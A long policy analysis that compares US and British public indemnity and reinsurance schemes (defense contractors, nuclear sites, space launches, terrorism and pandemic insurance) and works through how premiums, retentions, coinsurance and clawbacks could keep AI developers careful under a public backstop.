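When the government buys reinsurance, it learns what private reinsurers would charge for part of its risk, but Congress can ignore that price too. FEMA bought $1.04 billion of reinsurance for its flood insurance program in 2017 and collected all of it after Hurricane Harvey. The reinsurers had to charge enough to make the deal worthwhile, but homeowners kept their discounts on flood premiums.

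A federal review council went further in May 2026 and recommended moving some flood policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the insurers would take the safest or best-priced homes and leave the rest to FEMA, which cannot refuse a customer for being too risky. Because there are only a few AI developers, losing one safe developer to private insurers could leave the government with a far more dangerous group. Requiring private insurers to take the same percentage of every developer's risk would prevent this, if they were willing to insure even the most dangerous developer.

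## Indemnities for defense, nuclear and space contractors

The United States promises to pay damages that defense contractors, operators of government nuclear sites and rocket companies might owe, and unlike federal flood, pension and crop insurance, it charges nothing for this protection. The promises come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Public Law 85-804 of 1958 and a 1988 law on commercial space launches. These laws are close precedents for an AI indemnity because they protect private companies whose work could do more damage than insurers will cover.

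### Defense contracts

Public Law 85-804 lets the President exempt agencies from the usual contracting rules when that would help national defense. Under Executive Order 10789, the military and certain other agencies can use this power to indemnify a contractor against risks that its contract defines as "unusually hazardous" or nuclear. An official ranked at or above the secretary of a military department must approve each indemnity in advance.

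Under a standard contract clause, if the defined risk causes deaths, injuries or property damage, the government pays whatever the contractor's insurance does not. The contracting officer decides how much insurance the contractor must carry. The clause sets no limit on the government's payments and charges the contractor no fee. It covers losses caused by negligence, but not those that the contractor's senior managers cause through willful misconduct or bad faith.

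Federal agencies normally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. The executive order lifts that limit for these indemnities, so the promise binds the government immediately. Congress might still have to appropriate the money for a very large claim.

In September 1998, the Secretary of the Army approved such an indemnity for the maker of the anthrax vaccine that the military was giving its troops. The defined risks included severe reactions and the possibility that the vaccine would not protect some recipients. The Army had little choice, since the company was the only licensed American producer. It is unclear how much the government has paid under all such clauses.

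NASA has a similar power for launches it buys. Under the U.S. Code, it can indemnify a launch provider against third-party claims from risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The indemnity applies only above the provider's insurance and up to a fixed ceiling.

Charging defense contractors a premium would often be pointless because the government is also the customer. Suppose the Army charged the vaccine maker $5 million a year. If the contract reimbursed the company's costs, the company would add the $5 million to its bill, and the Army would end up paying the premium itself. Under a fixed-price contract, a safer company could include a smaller premium in its bid and undercut its rivals, but the vaccine maker had no rivals. An AI developer that sells mostly to private customers could not pass the premium back to the government this way.

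It is unclear whether any AI developer has sought or received this clause. In 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and their unpublished terms could include an indemnity. Any such indemnity would cover only the risks that the contract defines. An indemnity for a developer's work on military planning would pay nothing if its model failed in hospitals, banks and power companies, as in the $200 billion example.

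### The Energy Department's nuclear contractors

The Price-Anderson Act covers the government's own nuclear sites separately from commercial power plants. The Energy Department indemnifies the companies that run its laboratories and weapons plants against claims from the public after a nuclear incident. A 2005 law capped this indemnity at $10 billion and tied the cap to inflation. The contractors pay no fee and need private insurance only if the department requires it. As with the defense clause, the department can commit to the indemnity before Congress appropriates the money.

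The government has paid claims under this indemnity. In 2016, Dow Chemical and Rockwell agreed to pay $375 million to people who owned land near Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant where the two companies had made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department covered the settlement, which came 26 years after the lawsuit began.

The Energy Department's indemnity covers even a contractor's willful misconduct, but the department can still punish the contractor. Since 1988 it has been able to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. It also owns the sites, writes the contracts and decides whether to renew them.

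### Who pays after a commercial reactor accident

The government has made no comparable promise to the owners of large commercial reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, explains in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that their cover starts with private insurance. The owner of each site must buy $500 million of cover for damage to the public. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the cover.

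If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds up the money available for one accident:

*95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion*

Reactor owners can pay their shares over time. *Price-Anderson Indemnification*, an archived Energy Department page, gives the limits per reactor after the 2005 law as $95.8 million in total and $15 million a year, so full payment would take more than six years.

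If the scheme's industry pool runs out, each owner may owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. After that, the NRC explains, Congress must determine whether victims need more help, but it does not have to provide any. The scheme therefore has no government-paid layer, though people often describe it as having one. Trout and colleagues make this mistake in their July 2026 report, which describes a first layer from insurers, a second from the industry and a third from the government.

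The difference matters in a very large accident. The table divides $30 billion of damage to the public.

| Source of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's private insurance | $0.5 billion |
| Pooled payments from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $13.7 billion |

The Act also limits what the owners owe, so victims could not sue them for the missing $13.7 billion. Commercial reactors have a liability cap and no state indemnity above it. An AI scheme that copied current nuclear law would leave the same gap.

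The pool has never had to pay. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million they had available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The accident showed that private insurers can pay quickly, but it was far too small to test the industry's payments or Congress's willingness to help.

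### The fee that depended on reactor size

People probably still believe in a government layer because the government once provided one. The original Act set total liability at $560 million and had the government indemnify reactor owners for up to $500 million of it. In 1975 Congress began replacing this indemnity with payments from the industry, initially $5 million per reactor. By 1982 there were 80 large reactors, whose owners could contribute $400 million. Together with the $160 million that private insurers offered at the time, this covered the full $560 million, and the indemnity for large reactors ended.

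The government still indemnifies reactors with less than 100,000 kilowatts of electrical capacity and some facilities that handle nuclear materials. According to an older NRC document, the indemnity covers up to $500 million per incident, within a $560 million limit.

Owners paid the government a fee for the old indemnity. The law set it at $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce:

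*yearly fee = $30 × thermal capacity in megawatts*

The owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore paid $90,000 a year for the indemnity. That fee would equal the expected payout only if the chance of losing the full $500 million was about 1 in 5,600 a year. Insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which would imply an annual fee of $1.25 million if every serious incident used up the indemnity. Three Mile Island did not use any of it, so the fee needed to match the expected payout might have been much lower.

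Trout criticized this fee for rewarding smaller plants but not safer ones. In the example, an owner would save $9,000 a year by designing a reactor a tenth smaller, but nothing by training its operators better and halving the chance of a meltdown.

The system earned the government modest net revenue, according to Trout and colleagues. But a scheme that insures against rare disasters will usually make money for decades even if it charges too little, so the surplus is weak evidence that the price was right.

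### The maximum probable loss of a launch

For commercial space launches, the government estimates the risk of each activity but uses the estimate to decide how much private insurance the company needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, calculates a maximum probable loss. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines this as the greatest loss from injuries and property damage "reasonably expected to result" from the activity. For harm to the public, losses count as reasonably expected if their probability is at least 1 in 10 million. In symbols, the maximum probable loss is the largest *x* for which

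*P(loss ≥ x) ≥ 1/10,000,000*

To find the maximum probable loss, the FAA has to estimate where debris would land if a rocket failed and how many people and buildings it might hit. Suppose the FAA finds a 1 in 1 million chance of an accident that costs $100 million and a 1 in 50 million chance of one that costs $2 billion. The maximum probable loss is $100 million, because the larger accident is too unlikely to count.

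The company must then buy that much liability insurance or show that it could pay the claims itself. The U.S. Code limits the requirement to $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. The limit is lower if the world insurance market does not offer that much coverage at a reasonable cost. The companies taking part in a launch also waive most claims against each other, which leaves more of the insurance for claims by outsiders.

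The government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion at late-2026 prices, above the required insurance, and it charges no premium for this. In the example, it would owe $1.9 billion after the larger accident, but the chance of that is 1 in 50 million, so the expected cost is $38. More generally, if the insurance equals the maximum probable loss, the chance of a larger loss is below 1 in 10 million, so the expected federal payment is less than $400 per launch, which would hardly be worth collecting as a premium.

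By contrast, leaving out the premium on an AI indemnity would give each developer a subsidy worth $1.5 billion a year, assuming a 1 percent yearly risk and $150 billion at stake, as in the earlier example.

### SpaceX's Starship license

The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for SpaceX's Starship shows how the requirement works. The March 2024 version requires $48 million of liability insurance for ground preparations in Texas and $500 million for the flight. If the flight caused $2 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the government could pay the other $1.5 billion. SpaceX would remain responsible for any damages above the federal ceiling.

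The required insurance varies with the activity. Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets* reported that an earlier license for a Starship prototype required $300 million for work before launch and $198 million for the flight. A company that lowers its maximum probable loss can buy less insurance, which gives it some financial reward for safety.

That reward weakens at the legal limit. Since the FAA can require at most $500 million of insurance, the Starship license does not show whether the rocket's maximum probable loss is $500 million or several times as much. If it is higher, SpaceX could make the flight somewhat safer without reducing the insurance it needs, and the government's exposure would be larger than the earlier calculation suggests. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss that used up the whole federal layer, the expected payment would be about $40,000 per flight, which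 is still small compared with the cost of a launch.

The federal promise also holds only to the extent that Congress has provided the money. If a court finds that claims may exceed the required insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. Special rules prevent the plan from stalling in a Senate committee, but the Senate can still vote it down. The plan also cannot exceed $1.5 billion, even though the ceiling on payments rises with inflation, so victims of a larger accident might need Congress to pass another law.

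The government will not pay for damage from a company's willful misconduct, but it may pay from the first dollar for a kind of loss that insurers usually exclude. Copying this rule for AI could be expensive. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts and critical infrastructure failures, so the government might have to pay the first $20 billion of a catastrophe as well as the losses above it.

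No launch appears to have triggered a federal indemnity payment so far. The indemnity covers launches whose operators submit a complete license application by September 30, 2028, according to the law as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Congress moved the date from 2025 in a defense bill, SpaceNews reported in December 2024. It was the ninth extension since 1999, and some of the nine lasted only a year. None added a premium, which suggests that an expiry date alone would not lead Congress to start charging AI developers for a free indemnity.

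### What the government does instead of charging

The table compares the arrangements as they now stand. The column for commercial reactors covers only large ones.

| | Defense contracts | Energy Department contractors | Commercial reactors | Commercial launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss from a risk defined in the contract | Nuclear incident in work for the department | Nuclear incident | Public's claims exceed required insurance |
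| Private cover first | Contracting officer decides | None unless the department requires it | $500 million per site, then about $15 billion from the industry | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million |
| Ceiling on state payments | None | $10 billion, indexed since 2005 | No payment promised | $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |
| Charge by the state | None | None | None | None |
| Main exclusions | Willful misconduct or bad faith by senior managers | Acts of war, workers' compensation | Acts of war, workers' compensation | Willful misconduct |
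| Does Congress need to act first? | Not for the promise to bind | Not for the promise to bind | Yes, for any further relief | Yes, before any payment |
| Claims paid | Total unclear | Includes $375 million for Rocky Flats | About $71 million after Three Mile Island, from private insurers | None apparent |

None of these arrangements charges a company according to the risk it creates, so indemnity without risk pricing is the usual American practice. The government controls the risk in other ways. As a customer, the military can specify how a contractor does dangerous work and refuse to buy from a careless one. The NRC can change the rules for every reactor at once. After Three Mile Island, it began requiring insurance for the cost of cleaning up a damaged site, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

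A launch license gives the FAA even more direct control. The 2024 license covered only Starship's third flight, required an FAA safety inspector at the launch site, and gave SpaceX 90 days to report any problem on the ground that could affect public safety. The FAA also reviewed the failure of the eighth flight before allowing the ninth, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. For a company that wants to fly often, the risk of being grounded is a much stronger reason to be careful than a premium of $400 or even $40,000.

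These methods would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can watch a launch because it takes place at a known time and place, but a model can cause a catastrophe months after its release, inside the systems of a customer that the developer has never met. The government buys some AI services, but it could not use those purchases to control a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere.

A license could require the $400 million safety measures in the earlier example, so no premium would be needed to encourage them. But the regulator would have to know that the measures existed and were worth their cost. Rocket engineers and nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of tests and failures when they write such rules. AI regulators know much less about which safeguards work. A premium would give developers a reason to find out, provided that someone could measure the result.

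## Public reinsurance for terrorism and pandemics

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) makes the US government a reinsurer. After a terrorist attack, the government pays insurers part of what they owe their customers. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, as with the contractor indemnities.

After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, as did the reinsurers that had reimbursed about two-thirds of their losses, according to the US Treasury. This threatened construction projects that needed insurance to get loans, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would also withdraw cover after an AI catastrophe. They estimate that $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

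### How the law divides a loss

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial policy, on terms similar to the rest of the policy. It does not set the price, and customers can decline the cover.

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions, such as attacks on certain aircraft), and form part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. No Secretary has certified any event as an act of terrorism, including the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

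Insurers' losses from certified acts must also exceed $200 million in a calendar year, a threshold called the program trigger. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the previous year in the types of insurance that TRIA covers. The government pays 80 percent of the rest. For an insurer with premiums *P* and losses *ℓ* above its deductible,

*federal payment = 0.8 × (ℓ − 0.2 × P)*

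Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $100 billion of damage, half of it insured against terrorism. Ten insurers owe $5 billion each, and each earned $10 billion in eligible premiums in 2025. Each pays a $2 billion deductible and 20 percent of the remaining $3 billion, or $600 million. The government pays each insurer $2.4 billion.

The Treasury then recovers its money through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. The amount it must recover depends on a benchmark equal to the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. If insurers have paid less than the benchmark, the Treasury must recover its payments up to the difference and collect 140 percent of that amount. In the example, insurers have paid $26 billion, so the Treasury must recover its full $24 billion and collects $33.6 billion.

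| Payer | When claims are paid | After recoupment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, through deductibles | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Insurers, through their 20 percent share | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Federal government | $24 billion | gains $9.6 billion |
| Commercial policyholders, through surcharges | nothing | $33.6 billion |
| Businesses without terrorism cover | $50 billion | $50 billion |

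The surcharges would equal about 10 percent of one year's eligible premiums, which were $327 billion in 2025. Even businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay them.

TRIA covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year, including the insurers' share. If the same ten insurers faced $200 billion of claims, they would pay $36 billion and the government $64 billion. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing above the limit, so the other $100 billion would go unpaid unless Congress acted. The Treasury would have to recover only $22.7 billion of its payments, for which it would collect about $31.8 billion. Recovering the rest would be optional.

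The government's share also depends on which insurers the attack affects. If one insurer with $10 billion in premiums owed the entire $50 billion from the first example, the government would pay $38.4 billion instead of $24 billion, because only that insurer's deductible would apply.

### Take-up and private capacity

Insurers earned about $64.1 billion from terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, excluding captives, and paid none of it to the government for reinsurance. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, notes that the federal terrorism insurance program has never had to pay a claim. As with the old nuclear indemnity, a long run without claims is weak evidence that the program costs taxpayers almost nothing, though insurers' lobbyists cite it as such.

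The share of business insurance policies that include terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent by 2006, and was 76 percent in 2025. But only 41 percent of the total limits on property policies included terrorism cover in 2025, down from 51 percent in 2024. The figure for liability policies rose from 59 to 77 percent over the same period. These figures exclude workers' compensation, which state law requires to cover terrorism.

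Most businesses pay little for terrorism cover. About 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, include it at no extra charge. When insurers do charge for it as part of a wider policy, it averages 2.3 to 2.8 percent of the premium. It costs about $27 per $1 million of cover within a wider policy, compared with $554 for a separate terrorism policy under TRIA. High-risk businesses tend to buy the separate policies.

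Private insurers also sold 3,865 terrorism policies without federal support in 2025, for a total of $212 million. The average policy cost $54,731, compared with $45,044 for a separate policy with federal support. The Treasury could not tell how much of the difference came from the lack of support and how much from larger policies.

Private reinsurance for terrorism has grown since 2002, though more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters. Insurers can still exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows, so even with free federal reinsurance they do not cover all of the worst cases.

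It is hard to know how much of this the program caused. The Treasury relies on its yearly data call and on comments from interested groups, mostly insurers, brokers and their customers. It has no similar market without TRIA, in another country or period, to use as a comparison. The broker Aon credits the program with an 80 percent fall in the price of property terrorism cover, but prices might have fallen anyway as the shock of 2001 faded and no large attack followed.

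In 2004, Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by studying share prices around 13 events leading to its passage. Shares in construction, property and similar industries mostly fell, though they should have risen if investors had expected large benefits. Brown and colleagues suggested that the law might have displaced better private solutions or made investors expect less federal aid after an attack. Share prices also react to other news, so the study is only moderate evidence against the program.

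### Moral hazard when terrorists choose the target

There is little direct evidence on whether cheap terrorism cover makes businesses less careful. A building owner who gets this cover at no extra charge saves nothing on the premium by adding barriers or guards, which suggests some moral hazard. But there has been no large attack in which insured and uninsured buildings could be compared.

Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani showed in a 2005 theoretical model that protecting one building can lead terrorists to attack another, so owners may buy more protection than is good for society. Suppose a $500,000 barrier reduces the expected loss at one office by $1 million but raises it by $800,000 at the office next door. The owner has a reason to buy the barrier even though it leaves society $300,000 worse off. Cheap insurance can help in such cases by discouraging excessive protection.

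An AI developer that makes its own model safer does not normally make a rival's model more dangerous. Criminals who can no longer misuse the safer model might switch to the rival's, but a safeguard against accidents or loss of control should lower the total risk. The strongest theoretical case for subsidizing terrorism insurance therefore mostly does not apply to AI.

### The debate over renewal

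TRIA expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034. According to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, the bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. It would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun deciding whether to certify an attack.

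The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. The two bills "differ on key thresholds", according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026). Insurers hoped for a final law by the end of the year, but Congress does not appear to have enacted one by early December.

Insurers and property owners want the program renewed early because policies sold in 2026 and 2027 can run past its expiry date. When earlier renewals came late, some insurers added clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if the program ended. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, says a two-week lapse around the start of 2015 caused technical loan defaults and slowed financing. BOMA has an interest in renewal, but lenders do often require terrorism insurance.

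The main dispute in 2026 was over thresholds, not whether insurers should pay for federal cover. Congress has nevertheless gradually reduced the government's share of the risk. The program trigger rose from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020, and deductibles rise automatically as premiums grow. The recoupment benchmark, which reflects those deductibles, rose from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. The Treasury has not seen these changes disrupt the market. Trout's AI program could use a similar schedule to move risk to private companies.

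### Britain's Pool Re

Britain has charged for public terrorism reinsurance since 1993. After an Irish Republican Army bomb devastated part of the City of London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and insurers and the government set up Pool Re. Insurers own it, and the Treasury promises to lend it unlimited money if its funds run out.

Member insurers pay Pool Re a premium for reinsurance and bear part of each loss themselves. Pool Re invests the premiums and uses them to pay claims. It has paid more than £600 million in claims without borrowing from the Treasury, and it would repay any government loan from later premiums. Since 2015 it has passed about half of its premium income to the government in return for the guarantee.

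Pool Re buys reinsurance from private companies so that more money is available to cover losses before the taxpayer has to pay. Its first purchase, in 2015, provided £1.8 billion of cover. In 2019 it issued a £75 million catastrophe bond for terrorism. A US program could do the same, but TRIA has no premium income to pay for it.

For most of its history, Pool Re based its prices mainly on a property's value and location, with central London the most expensive zone and rural areas among the cheapest. These prices discouraged businesses from concentrating property in likely targets but did not reward owners for better security. Pool Re later introduced a 7.5 percent discount for businesses that passed a security assessment, and it planned to switch in 2025 to prices based on a model of each insurer's whole portfolio.

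A discount of 7.5 percent may be too small to change policyholders' behavior much. On a terrorism premium of £10,000, it saves £750 a year, which would not pay for a security guard. On the $1.5 billion AI premium in the earlier example, it would save $112.5 million, less than half the $250 million reduction needed to make the safety measures worth buying.

Pool Re's history also shows how a definition can leave out real losses. After the 2017 attack at London Bridge and Borough Market, police closed the area for days. Many businesses lost income but had no physical damage, so the scheme did not cover their losses. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re cover such losses. An AI program could have the same problem if a new kind of harm fell outside its definition of a covered event.

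### The pandemic proposals of 2020

The coronavirus pandemic led to attempts to copy TRIA. In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which would have reinsured insurers that chose to cover businesses' lost income. The program would have started paying after $250 million of losses and stopped at $750 billion a year. Each insurer would have paid a deductible of 5 percent of its premiums and 5 percent of the remaining losses.

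The insurer in the terrorism example, with $10 billion in premiums and $5 billion in claims, would pay $2.6 billion under TRIA. Under the pandemic bill it would have paid $725 million, consisting of a $500 million deductible and $225 million of the claims above it. The government would have paid the remaining $4.275 billion, again without charging a premium in advance.

Insurers' trade associations opposed the bill even on those terms. They argued that pandemics are uninsurable and proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program instead. Under that program, businesses would have bought protection from the government, with insurers handling the sales and paperwork but bearing none of the losses. Once the President declared a viral emergency, a business could have received up to 80 percent of its payroll and other operating costs for three months. It would not have needed to prove its exact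 losses, so the money could have arrived quickly.

Neither plan got a vote in either chamber. Insurers would not support a plan that left them with part of the risk, while many businesses wanted insurers to bear some of it. Congress was also already giving businesses money through the Paycheck Protection Program, which eventually provided about $800 billion in loans, most of them later forgiven. Businesses that had received this help without paying a premium had less reason to campaign for an insurance scheme, and the subject lost urgency as the economy reopened.

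Insurers had good reason to fear having to cover losses from pandemic closures. Their trade association estimated in 2020 that closures were costing small businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The industry's surplus was about $800 billion, enough to cover those losses for roughly two to three months.

Suppose a pool covers 1,000 restaurants for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim. If unrelated fires cause the claims, the pool will get about ten a year and very rarely more than 20. Premiums of $10,000 each cover the average year, and a reserve of $10 million covers the excess in almost any bad year. If a pandemic causes all the claims, the pool will get none in most years and 1,000 in a pandemic year, when that year's premiums would cover only 1 percent of the $1 billion owed.

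Adding restaurants in other countries to the pool would not help, because the same pandemic would close them too. The pool can spread the loss only over time, by saving for about a century or by borrowing after the disaster. Governments can usually borrow on that scale, but private insurers cannot.

A terrorist attack normally damages one area, which is why foreign reinsurers could absorb so much of the loss in 2001. An AI catastrophe might be equally local if, for example, a model damaged a single power grid. But a flaw in a model that hospitals and banks use around the world would produce claims more like those from a pandemic. In that case, a pool of private insurers would add little capacity, and the state would carry most of the loss.

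### A federal backstop for cyberattacks

Officials have also considered public reinsurance for cyberattacks, which can spread through widely used software much as an AI failure might. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic attacks warranted a federal insurance response. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy included that assessment among its objectives, and the Treasury later concluded that the idea deserved further study. Congress has not created such a program.

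TRIA already covers some cyberattacks. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that commercial cyber policies in the eligible types of insurance qualify, but an attack still has to meet the law's definition of terrorism. The law would probably not apply if hackers shut down hospitals to collect a ransom, without trying to influence the public or the government. It would not apply to a faulty software update either.

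The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the Treasury in a May comment to recommend a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber risks. It argued that terrorism is probably a small part of what companies want cyber insurance to cover, and that private reinsurers cannot remove the market's limits. Insurers sell over $14 billion of cyber cover a year, but the think tank says gaps and volatile prices persist.

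The Treasury's June report to Congress went less far in its main conclusions, saying that TRIA could respond to cyber terrorism but that the variety of possible cyber losses complicated this. The Treasury has modeled how insurers' policies would respond to several cyber events, including a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system. It also set up a research center with the National Science Foundation to improve models of terrorism and catastrophic cyber risks.

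The think tank's proposal focuses on risks that insurers already cover. If insurers applied their new AI exclusions to cyber policies, a backstop limited to existing cover would leave out much of the damage from AI. Congress could prevent this by requiring insurers to offer cover for AI damage in exchange for federal reinsurance, as TRIA does for terrorism.

### Insuring the company that creates the danger

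TRIA and the proposed cyber program mainly protect potential victims, such as hospitals, which can improve their security but do not decide whether terrorists build a bomb or a software company releases a flawed update. An AI developer decides how to train its model, which safeguards to use and when to release it, so cheap insurance for developers could increase the danger much more than cheap terrorism or cyber insurance would.

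Suppose a private insurer covers all of the developer's $200 billion liability in the earlier example, and the government reinsures 80 percent of it for free. The insurer bears the remaining $40 billion, so safety measures that lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.7 percent reduce its expected claims by $120 million a year. Even if the insurer passes on the full saving through a lower premium, the developer will not spend $400 million on the measures. Under ordinary liability, an uninsured developer with $50 billion of assets would save $150 million from the same measures, so free reinsurance gives it less reason to be careful than having no insurance.

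Charging the insurer the expected cost of the government's share would raise the saving by another $480 million, to the full $600 million, but only if the charge depended on each developer's risk and the insurer passed it on to that developer. Later surcharges on the whole industry would not have this effect, because careful and reckless developers would pay the same rate.

TRIA's deductible, which is 20% of an insurer's premiums, would also work badly for a specialized AI insurer. If an insurer with $1 billion in premiums had to pay a $20 billion claim, its deductible would be only $200 million, and the government would pay $15.84 billion. If a general insurer with $50 billion in premiums had sold the same policy, its deductible would be $10 billion, and the government would pay $8 billion. A developer that insured itself through a captive could also reduce the deductible by paying the captive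 a lower premium. A fixed dollar deductible would avoid both problems.

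## Keeping developers careful under a public backstop

### How accurate the premium must be

No state can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe perfectly, so it matters how inaccurate the premium can be and still make developers careful.

In the example used so far, safety measures costing $400 million a year cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. Suppose the fee reflects only a fraction *f* of any true change in risk. With a retention of $50 billion, the developer saves $150 million a year on its own expected losses, and up to another $450 million on the fee. Its total gain, in millions of dollars, is

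*150 + 450f*

It buys the measures only if this gain is at least $400 million, so *f* must be at least 56 percent. With no retention, the gain is $600*f* million, so *f* must be at least 67 percent.

More generally, if *L* is the loss, *K* the retention, *C* the yearly cost of a safeguard and *d* the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability, the lowest *f* that works is

*f = (C/d − K) ÷ (L − K)*

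| Retention | Developer's assets | Saving on its own losses | Saving on a perfectly priced fee | Lowest *f* that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | nothing | $600 million | 67% |
| $20 billion | $50 billion | $60 million | $540 million | 63% |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 million | $450 million | 56% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $300 million | $300 million | 33% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $150 million | $300 million | 83% |

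A higher retention partly makes up for a poorly priced premium, but only while the developer can pay it. In the last row, the developer owes the first $100 billion of losses but has only $50 billion in assets. The $50 billion it can't pay doesn't deter it, and victims would not receive that money. The state charges no fee for this shortfall because it hasn't promised to cover it. The state would have to set each developer's retention according to its assets and check those assets regularly.

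These thresholds are hard to meet. A 7.5 percent discount like Pool Re's, given for measures that cut the risk by 30 percent, gives an *f* of 25 percent. If the state's estimate of the risk is ten times too low, *f* is 10 percent. But a premium that tracks risk poorly can still encourage the cheapest safeguards. If the same measures cost $200 million instead of $400 million, an *f* of 11 percent would be enough with the $50 billion retention.

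### Coinsurance

A developer with a $20 billion retention and 10 percent coinsurance would pay $38 billion of the $200 billion loss. That gives it the same incentive to prevent the catastrophe as a plain $38 billion retention, but a stronger incentive to contain it. Suppose that shutting a model down quickly would limit the damage to $100 billion. With the plain retention, the developer would still pay $38 billion. With coinsurance, it would pay $28 billion. The premium cannot reward the shutdown in the same way, because the developer paid it before the accident.

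Coinsurance stops giving a developer a financial reason to limit further damage once its share of the loss exceeds what it can pay. On a $1 trillion loss, the same terms would cost the developer $118 billion. A developer with $50 billion would gain nothing by reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $900 billion.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that retentions and coinsurance are just the absence of insurance, so insurers deserve no credit for their effects. Trout partly agrees but answers that even small ones can change behavior by more than their size suggests. He cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which studied how patients' use of medical care changed when they paid part of the cost. The experiment is weak evidence about how a company would handle a very rare accident. For a state designing an indemnity, how much the developer still has at stake matters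 more than whether insurers deserve credit.

### Clawbacks from profits, managers and investors

A clawback can take money that the developer has not yet earned. Suppose the developer pays a $20 billion retention immediately and then owes the state $60 billion, in today's money, out of later profits. If it expects to pay all of this, it has $80 billion at stake, which is more than its current assets. The fee then has to cover only the remaining $120 billion, so an *f* of 44 percent is enough.

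The owners might prefer to let the company fail rather than spend years repaying the state. Much of a developer's value lies in its employees, and Trout points out that California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. The state could end up with a claim on a company whose engineers had all left for a new one.

A clawback's deterrent effect also depends on what the owners fear most. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If they mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident, they may take even more care than a company that could pay any damages. If they mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales, they take less care than one would expect from their limited assets alone. An AI start-up that is running out of cash may worry much more about a rival's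 next model than about a clawback it would face only after a catastrophe.

Managers have their own reasons to neglect rare accidents. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written about catastrophic technologies, as saying that managers hold their positions for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter. A state could require part of their pay to stay in a trust for perhaps ten years and confiscate it if a catastrophe occurred. For a manager with $100 million in the trust, the safety measures would reduce the expected loss by $300,000 a year. A $1 million bonus for releasing a model early would outweigh that. Taking $100 million from each of 20 managers would recover only 1 percent of the $200 billion, so the clawback would have to be justified by deterrence.

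Recovering money from investors would require an exception to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. For example, the law could make shareholders return dividends and the proceeds of share sales from the previous five years. Large investors would then have a reason to ask about safeguards before they paid for a training run. But small shareholders could not inspect the company, and collecting from many of them would be hard. If investors couldn't tell safe developers from dangerous ones, the exception would also make it more expensive for both to raise money.

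### Recoupment from the whole industry

Instead of pursuing only the developer at fault, the state could recover its $150 billion from the industry. If there are five developers and the one responsible has spent everything on its retention, the other four owe $37.5 billion each. (The American terrorism program, by contrast, would collect from businesses that buy insurance.)

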